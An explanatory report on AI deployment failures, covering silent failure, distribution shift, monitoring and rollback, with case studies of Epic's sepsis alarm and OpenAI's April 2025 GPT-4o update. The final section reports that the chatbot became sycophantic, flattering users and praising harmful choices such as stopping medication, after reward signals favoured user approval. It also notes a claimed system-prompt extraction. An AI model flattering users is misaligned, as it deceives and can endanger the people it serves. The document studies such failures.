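# How AI systems fail in deployment: silent failure, detection and rollback

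## What counts as a failure of a deployed AI system

An AI system is deployed once people or other programs begin to rely on its output, such as when nurses act on its alarms, a shop orders stock based on its forecasts, or a passenger gets into a car it steers. Developers normally test a system first by counting how many examples with known answers it gets right. Systems with good test results still fail in use. Documented cases include a hospital alarm, chatbots, a filter for automated web traffic, robotaxis and coding agents. Often the servers stay up during the failure, answers come back quickly and nothing in the logs looks wrong.

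An AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that a training procedure has fitted to examples. The deployed system consists of the model, the data feeds that supply its inputs, the serving software that loads it and carries requests and answers, the settings, the interface, and the people who use it. For a language model, the settings include the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

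*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), the lecture notes of a Stanford course on machine learning, defines a failure as a violation of one or more of the expectations people have of the system. For example, people might expect an English-French translator to return a translation within a second and to get 99% of translations right. If nothing comes back, the system has violated the first expectation. One wrong translation doesn't violate either expectation, because the second allows some errors, but a steady run of wrong translations violates the second. So recognizing a failure of quality usually requires knowing the error rate over many answers.

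Engineers defined reliability long before they had AI. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, quote the definition in international standards, by which a reliable system performs its required functions "under stated conditions for a specified period of time". This definition is hard to apply to AI because the conditions often go unstated. A test result applies in deployment only while certain assumptions hold, such as that a thermometer still reports Celsius or that customers still shop roughly as they did last year.

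### Where a failure can start

Six starting points cover most of what can go wrong.

- Input data: a feed stops, a field changes its format, or a program fills in missing values incorrectly.
- The model: it learned the wrong pattern, or it does badly on rare cases that its training examples hardly contained.
- Serving software: an engineer deploys an old version of the model by accident, or a program between the user and the model garbles the reply.
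- Settings and prompts: someone lowers the threshold for an alarm, or rewords a system prompt, and thousands of answers change although the model is the same.
- The interface to people: a bug in an app forces users to behave differently, or an alarm goes off so often that staff stop reading it.
- The world: a competitor changes its prices, or the product launches in a new region.

Lin and Zhang use a finer division of 11 layers, from hardware and electrical power up to the reasoning of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering). They stack the layers because faults can spread from one to another. A memory error in a processor can corrupt the numbers inside a model and make it misclassify things, which gives the user little indication of where the fault began. Todd Underwood, who led Google's reliability engineering for machine learning, similarly observed in *SRE for ML* (2021)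 that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled data pipelines, resource shortages or serving configuration. He listed as unsolved the question of whether quality problems should go to the people who built the model, who understand what it should do, or to the people who run the systems, who understand what probably broke.

Some of these starting points are easy to overlook because people often don't think of them as changes. Engineers know that releasing new code alters the system, and they can first test the release in a staging environment, a copy of the system that real users do not touch. But new data also alter the system every day, without a release. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) therefore advises engineers to check data updates as well as code and configuration, by scoring each new snapshot of the model on labelled examples and monitoring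 the incoming data for anomalies.

The system can also change the world its data comes from. Suppose a music service ranks song A slightly above song B. Listeners see A first and click on it more, the next round of training treats those clicks as evidence of quality, and A rises further. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* calls this a degenerate feedback loop, and it happens even though every component works as designed.

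### What broke in one large Google pipeline

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience with one of the largest and oldest continuous ML pipelines at Google. A pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains a model on them and passes the result on for use. The paper sorts outages by whether the cause involved machine learning, and by whether it involved the distributed character of the pipeline, meaning that many machines share the work and have to coordinate. A majority of the outages were "not ML-centric".

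The abstract of the study gives no counts, and two later accounts of it give different figures. According to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, the two engineers looked at 96 failures and found that 60 had causes not directly related to ML, leaving 36 (37.5%) with causes that were. McGlohon, also a Google engineer, reported that 30% were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". Perhaps "inherent to" is a stricter test than "directly related to", but neither account explains the difference. Together they safely support only a rough estimate that three or four outages in ten were ML-related. The rest were mostly ordinary problems of large software systems, such as a scheduler running jobs wrongly or a program incorrectly joining data from several sources.

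The study is old and covers only one pipeline at one company. It predates commercial chatbots, and the Stanford notes predicted that the ML-specific share of outages would grow as the surrounding tools matured. According to McGlohon, the outages were drawn from postmortems, the reports that engineers write after an incident, so the count leaves out failures that nobody noticed. A model that gave slightly worse answers for a year without anyone catching it would not be among the 96.

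### Loud or silent, anticipated or unanticipated

A loud failure produces an error, a crash or an alarm that ordinary monitoring catches. In a silent failure, the system keeps returning output that looks normal but is wrong, or worse than before. Either type is unanticipated if nobody had built a test or alarm to look for that kind of failure. All four combinations occur, though people tend to assume that silent failures are simply the unanticipated ones.

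| | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | A new version of a model will not load, and the alarm for that event goes off. | Data from one region look unlike the usual data. Answers keep coming, but a check written for this purpose flags the change. |
| Unanticipated | A hundred programs retry a failed request at the same instant and swamp the service, which returns errors. | Two requests overwrite each other's record of a conversation. The chatbot replies as usual with part of the conversation missing. |

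Both anticipated examples come from Underwood's list of events that should count against a model's reliability target. The two unanticipated ones come from *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a catalogue of failures in gateways, the programs that pass an application's requests on to several companies' language models. Pandey and Singh encountered both while stress-testing a gateway against a simulated model provider.

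The loud failure began with a momentary error from the provider. All 100 test agents waited the same fixed interval and retried together, which overloaded the provider and set off another round of simultaneous retries. A quarter of the requests failed for good. The silent failure came from a shared store of conversation histories. Each request read a history, waited for the model's answer, and wrote the history back. If two requests did this at once, the one that finished last erased what the other had added. The gateway preserved continuity almost perfectly with 5 conversations running at a time, but with 100 the continuity score fell to about 28%, and fragments of one conversation turned up in another. Every request still returned HTTP 200, the web's code for success. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because they happened to be measuring whether the chatbot stayed consistent over a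 long conversation.

Whether a failure counts as unanticipated or silent depends on the team's tests and monitoring as well as on the fault. Engineers have known about synchronised retries for decades, under the name "thundering herd", so that failure was unanticipated only in the sense that this team had no test for it. Monitoring of speed and error codes missed the vanishing turns, but a measure of the conversation's content detected them at once. A team can make a silent failure detectable by building the right alarm, but only if someone has thought of it.

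### Why learned models tend to fail silently

An ordinary program that needs a date but receives a name will usually stop with an error. A model usually won't, because arithmetic works on any numbers. If a hospital's feed switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the model multiplies the new figures by the old weights and returns a risk score that looks like any other. A typical classifier for cats and dogs assigns two probabilities that add up to 1, even when the photograph shows a shoe. A language model's wrong answers are even easier to mistake for correct ones, since they come in fluent sentences.

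The other cause is that the correct answer arrives late or never. A navigation app gets the actual travel time when the trip ends and can compare it with its estimate within the hour. A service that recommends clothes may wait weeks for the customer to try them on. Feedback on fraud detection is slower still because customers typically have one to three months to dispute a charge, and a faulty model can let fraud through for that whole time. For a translation, there may never be a correct answer on file, and the reader often cannot judge it because they don't know the original language.

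While companies wait to learn the actual outcome, they use a substitute. For instance, they may count a recommendation as bad if nobody clicks it within a set time. A short window gives earlier warnings but mislabels recommendations that people click later. Twitter's advertising team found this in 2021, when most clicks on ads came within five minutes but some came hours later.

Evidence of a failure can appear outside the system itself. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* retells an unnamed executive's story about a model that forecast weekly grocery demand. It worked well at first, but a year later some goods were expiring on the shelves and others kept selling out. Inventory staff had been correcting the forecasts by hand, until the forecasts became too poor to use. No server had failed. This is one anecdote, but it fits Underwood's remark in *ML Outage Fable* (2021) that many incidents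 are "detected first in public" because model quality is hard to monitor.

Pandey and Singh argue that records of past failures contain too few silent ones, because the failures that monitoring catches are the ones that get reported and fixed, so bug trackers and postmortems fill up with loud failures. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it applies to the Google study too. However, Pandey and Singh's catalogue cannot measure the effect. It has five entries, two of them silent, and one of those two occurred in their own test setup. Their stronger claim, that the most severe failures are the silent ones, rests on the same two entries. They also present it as a finding that no entry concerns the behaviour of the model itself. But they admitted only failures with a fully explained mechanism and rejected reports such as "the model got worse". This rule would exclude most model-behaviour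 failures, however common they were.

### Distribution shift

Developers test a model on a sample of cases and assume that later cases will resemble it. Distribution shift is the failure of that assumption. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The probability of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor describes which inputs turn up, and the second how answers depend on inputs. Either can change while the other stays put.

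If P(x), the distribution of inputs, changes, the system receives a different mix of cases, as when ride requests rise in cold weather or a product launches in a new country. This is called covariate shift. The relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same, but the model may have learned it badly for kinds of input that were rare in its training data. If P(y | x) changes, the same input now calls for a different answer, which is called concept drift. In 2019, a person who searched for "Wuhan" probably wanted travel information, but a year later the same search was about COVID-19. Concept drift is harder to detect because statistical tests on the inputs can reveal a new mix of cases without any correct answers, but in pure concept drift the distribution of inputs doesn't change.

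Data shifts can be sudden, gradual or seasonal. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* attributes many apparent shifts to internal errors, such as bugs in the data pipeline or the wrong version of a model, rather than to changes in the world.

### Two measures and four ways to handle a change

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who has the disease, above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't indicate where to set the alarm threshold or how many alarms will result.

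Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. For example, an alarm might catch 80% of ill patients and also go off for 10% of healthy ones. If 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, it gives 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, a PPV of 67%. If only 20 are ill, it gives 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and the PPV drops to 14%, even though the model and its AUROC haven't changed.

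In a canary release, engineers send a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, to a new version and compare its results with the old version's before sending more. This protects users only if the comparison includes the quantity that goes wrong.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions and compares an outcome chosen in advance, such as how many people return the next day. Random assignment lets the company attribute a difference to the version rather than to the kind of people who used it. The test cannot show whether the versions differ on outcomes the company did not measure.

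In shadow running, engineers test a new model on live data and record its output, but nobody acts on it. This poses little risk to users. It cannot show how people would respond to the new answers, though, because they never see them.

Rollback returns a deployed system to an earlier version, and McGlohon advises engineers to make it easy. It helps most when there is a known-good version, one with evidence that it works under present conditions, since a version that worked in spring may be out of date by autumn. Rollback also doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, such as deleting a file.

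## A hospital sepsis alarm that underperformed unnoticed

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage the organs, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Treatment works best when it starts early, but the early signs are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), said it can be hard to know which infected patients can go home with antibiotics and which might need intensive care. An alarm that recognised sepsis a few hours before doctors did would let them start treatment sooner. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software covers about half of American patients, released a sepsis alarm.

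Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input, such as age, a laboratory result or a drug order, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means that training pushes the weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on coincidences in its training data. Epic developed the model on records from three health care organisations. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

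Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

### Nurses report too many alerts

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, in a week shortly before and a week shortly after each system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

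The alarm may have gone off more often because the model had become less accurate. Epic had built it before the pandemic, and a new disease had changed the mix of cases, so this could be an instance of distribution shift. Alternatively, the patients may really have been sicker, in which case a working alarm would also have gone off more often. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients, and more than a quarter of people hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

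The absence of healthier patients can explain only part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. If those patients had stayed away, none of them had had alerts, and nothing else had changed, the number of alerts would have remained at 953 and the share would have risen to 14% (953 of 6,634). The actual share was 21%, so there were also about 400 more alerts a day. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data don't show how many of these additional alerts were correct. They add that even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

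The nurses could notice how many alerts there were because they had to answer them, but they had no comparable way to notice how many were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's accuracy across a population. A nurse who answers an alert and finds no sepsis has seen one false alarm, and every alarm system produces some. Missed cases are even harder to notice because no alert appears. To find the error rate, someone has to review thousands of records, including those of patients who never had an alert.

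### Michigan checks the alarm against its records

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the case met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code along with measured signs of inflammation and organ failure. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis.

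The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 septic patients (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, and they were the ones an early warning could have helped most.

All of these hospitalisations took place before the pandemic, so the alarm was already performing badly when the nurses complained about a different problem in 2020. Michigan went back to using the alarm, and version 1 triggered the hospital's alerts until Michigan replaced it with version 2 in late 2024.

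Epic objected that the researchers behind the 2021 findings had chosen a low alert threshold (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The objection has some merit for false alarms, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer. But the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's own suggested range, and a higher one would have missed even more than 67% of the septic patients. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC.

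### How the doctors' suspicions got into the score

Epic's figure and Michigan's could both be correct, because they measured different things. Karandeep Singh, who co-authored the 2021 validation, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong in his view, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

The trouble began with the labels used to train the model. Epic had to mark each past patient as septic or not, and record when the sepsis began. According to Singh, it counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Billing habits vary between hospitals and departments, so bills are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis. Epic also set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. If doctors overlooked a case and nobody billed for it, the training data would label that patient as not septic. The model was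 therefore trained to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when, although an alarm is most useful for the cases they would miss.

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor who suspected sepsis ordered antibiotics, the model raised its score. The score may have been accurate, but the doctor learned nothing from it. This problem, in which the inputs contain information about the answer, is called label leakage. It makes a model look better in testing than it can be in use, when the doctor needs a warning before ordering antibiotics.

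When researchers score such models, they usually count every prediction made before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, which hides the leak. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 10:00, the model's score jumps at 10:15, and the patient's test results meet the criteria at 11:00. Researchers would credit the model with a warning 45 minutes in advance, even though the doctor acted 15 minutes before the score jumped.

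Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used for suspected sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. They evaluated the same model with three cut-off times. For each hospitalisation, they took the highest score before the cut-off, because that score determines whether an alert would have gone off. In the table, sensitivity is the share of septic patients the model flagged at the threshold of 6.

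| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the doctors' orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last cut-off, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 5% (the PPV) had sepsis. That was about the same as the share among all patients, so staff could have found as many cases by picking the same number of patients at random.

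The middle row is close to the 0.63 of the 2021 validation, which suggests that the earlier result, though poor, still credited the model with some cases doctors had already recognised. According to the university's account of the 2021 study, the researchers removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. However, Kamran and colleagues, including Singh, write that nobody had previously tested predictions made before treatment began.

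An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data about each patient, as Kamran and colleagues note, so the leak may not account for the whole drop. No one has separated the effect of the leaked orders from the effect of the billing labels. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a validation by Cull and colleagues, who identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, much as Epic had. In that validation, version 1 reached an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The hospital population was different, so the comparison is loose, but we would expect this result if the definition explained much of the gap.

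### Other hospitals, and Epic's reply

Harris Health, the public hospital system in Houston, switched on version 1 of the model in December 2022, about a year and a half after the Michigan study was published. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to its two emergency departments in 2023 (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). Only 7.6% of alerts preceded sepsis within the next six hours, and the alarm caught 14.7% of the cases in that window. When the researchers counted sepsis at any time during the stay, the PPV rose to 31%, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

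The model's performance varies a good deal between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The study found that version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers tentatively suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

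*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results from these nine hospitals with those of the two Michigan studies. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The eleven individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. They aren't fully independent, because the two Michigan studies cover the same hospital over overlapping periods. The meta-analysis also doesn't include the more favourable result from Cull and colleagues.

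In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the studies mostly concerned its first-generation models. The company said its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. This is a fair defence of the version Epic now recommends, since all the sepsis results in the meta-analysis are for version 1. But by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

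Some evidence also suggests that version 1 could help in the right setting. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, tested an early-warning system based on Epic's model in its emergency department. Patients whose clinicians could see the warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. Because the trial was randomised, it is stronger evidence about outcomes than any of the accuracy studies. However, it tested the alarm together with a particular response, in which pharmacists also received the warnings, so it doesn't show what happens when a hospital only switches the alerts on.

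### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the ones before. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition instead of billing codes. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected infection and their organ function gets measurably worse at around the same time. Researchers usually infer a suspected infection from an order for a culture together with antibiotics. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own past patients, which Epic calls localisation.

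Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 encounters at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth, all of which had localised the model. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which each site's model would catch 60% of septic patients. Specificity in the table is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the alarm did not go off.

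| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The AUROCs are much better than version 1's in earlier studies. The PPVs are still low. They follow from the other rows by this formula:

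PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. For Michigan this gives:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

For every 10,000 patients at Michigan, 410 have sepsis, and the alarm goes off for 246 of them. It also goes off for 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630 people, so staff have to check nearly 1,900 patients to find the 246.

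MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but not the highest PPV. Only 20% of its alarms were correct, compared with 26% at OHSU, where the AUROC was 0.85. MetroHealth's alarm went off for 4% of patients without sepsis, while OHSU's went off for 12%. OHSU's PPV was still higher because sepsis was over three times as common there. If MetroHealth's alarm had kept the same sensitivity and specificity at OHSU's prevalence, about half of its alarms would have been correct.

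The thresholds differ just as much. A patient with a score of 20 would set off the alarm at Michigan but not at any of the other three. A hospital that copied its threshold from another could easily get far more or far fewer alarms than it expected, even with no fault in the software.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before they had a blood count. The researchers left them out because Epic advises hospitals to disregard these early scores, which are unstable. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If the alarm catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it gives a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. It can't give one for most patients who arrive already very ill.

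After the switch, all four sites kept version 1 running in the background, hidden from staff, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 did better at every site. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, which is good evidence that the new model had reduced the leak. The comparison favours version 2 in one respect, because staff could see only its alerts. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the measured accuracy, but they found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

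### What the staff would experience

Most of these figures are calculated per hospital stay, but a patient at Michigan typically received 93 scores during a stay, and any of them could trigger an alert. Looking at individual scores, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. They recommend silencing further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first.

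Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that silencing alerts has a drawback. They tested version 2, without localisation, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. With one score per hospitalisation, the AUROC was 0.86. When they tested at each hour of the stay whether the patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. They also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm, which meant an early false alarm would silence a later correct one. The AUROC then fell to 0.53, close to guessing.

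Part of the fall from 0.86 to 0.62 comes from the usual calculation, which makes the model look better in two ways. For septic patients, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the stay, but most of those stays were short, which left less time for a false alarm.

The Tufts study's hourly result is much worse than the figures from other sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual scores with a four-hour horizon. The difference could be because the Tufts model had no local training, or because averaging over each hour of the stay is a harder test. The study is also a preprint from a single health system. Its result on muting is more worrying than its hourly result, because muting is a common remedy for too many alerts and few validations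 include it.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Sepsis has no definitive laboratory test, so all these figures depend on how it is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran a localised version 2 in shadow mode on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, and scored the same predictions against three definitions. Sepsis-3 is the definition most researchers use and the one used to train the model. SEP-1 comes from Medicare's rules for judging hospital quality. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event is used for public-health surveillance and requires a longer course of antibiotics. The PPVs below are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

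| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Every row used the same model, patients and scores. The AUROC was highest under SEP-1, but the PPV was well below that under Sepsis-3, because SEP-1 classifies fewer than half as many patients as septic as Sepsis-3 does. A vendor and a hospital could therefore report quite different results for the same alarm without either making an error.

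Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test that had exposed version 1's weakness, removing scores from after the doctors' orders. They conclude that version 2 did not perform significantly worse without those scores. Most of their results support this, but under Sepsis-3 the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The new model seems to depend much less on the doctors' suspicions than the old one did, though perhaps more than their conclusion implies.

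The labels still depend on what doctors do. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both require orders for cultures or antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody tested or treated is labeled as not having sepsis. The validation would then count an alarm for that patient as false and the absence of one as correct. Researchers can avoid this by having physicians review the records by hand, but this is slow for a sample of 200,000. These studies cannot show how often version 2 finds cases that doctors miss, and Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure whether it saves lives.

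## The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The chatbot became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they were wrong or about to do something harmful. OpenAI withdrew the update within five days. The problem came from relying on a poor proxy, user approval, much as Epic had relied on hospital bills to identify who was ill when it trained its sepsis alarm.

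Most of what is known about the causes comes from OpenAI itself, chiefly from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, whose accounts differ from the company's in a few places.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its *Model Release Notes* for Friday listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

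Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT also praised users who told it they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication.

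Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap to reduce the flattery. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the wording before and after the change, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. If his copies are genuine, OpenAI replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday, OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the earlier version by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

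OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which employees called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them, so it wasn't a known-good version for flattery. OpenAI didn't go back any further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

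### How rewards for approval can favour flattery

After a language model has learned to predict text, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. Each signal has a weight, and changing the weights changes the model's behaviour.

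The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of users, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback carries a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are:

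Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.2, so once feedback carries more than about 29% of the weight.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Now suppose one team adds the thumbs data with a weight of 20%, and another adds a different signal, weighted at 10%, that happens to favour the same answers to the same degree. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher. Even a small advantage matters, because training keeps pushing the model towards whichever answers score higher.

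OpenAI's account does not include the weights it used. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked. If so, lowering that one weight would have fixed the problem, but if OpenAI's own explanation is right, engineers also need to test changes in combination, even when each has passed its tests alone.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta with three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight training gave to answers likely to get a heart reaction. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the smaller weight on hearts raised heart reactions by 9.7% and the larger by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness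 fell further with the larger weight, so a company that chose the version with the most hearts would have picked the least helpful one. Weighting hearts too heavily also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Approval rewards are not the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it at successive stages of training in several families of models. In every family, the finished model was more sycophantic than the base model, and excessive validation of the user jumped during fine-tuning on example answers, which OpenAI does before reinforcement learning. Removing the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would therefore probably have reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy but not eliminated it.

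### Why four checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations scored the model's answers to fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Sycophancy tests already existed, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces them to work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems.

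The safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user could cause, along with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. They were unlikely to catch ordinary flattery, because a person who wants an opinion on a business plan isn't malicious. OpenAI doesn't say how this update scored, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had shortlisted the versions that did best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

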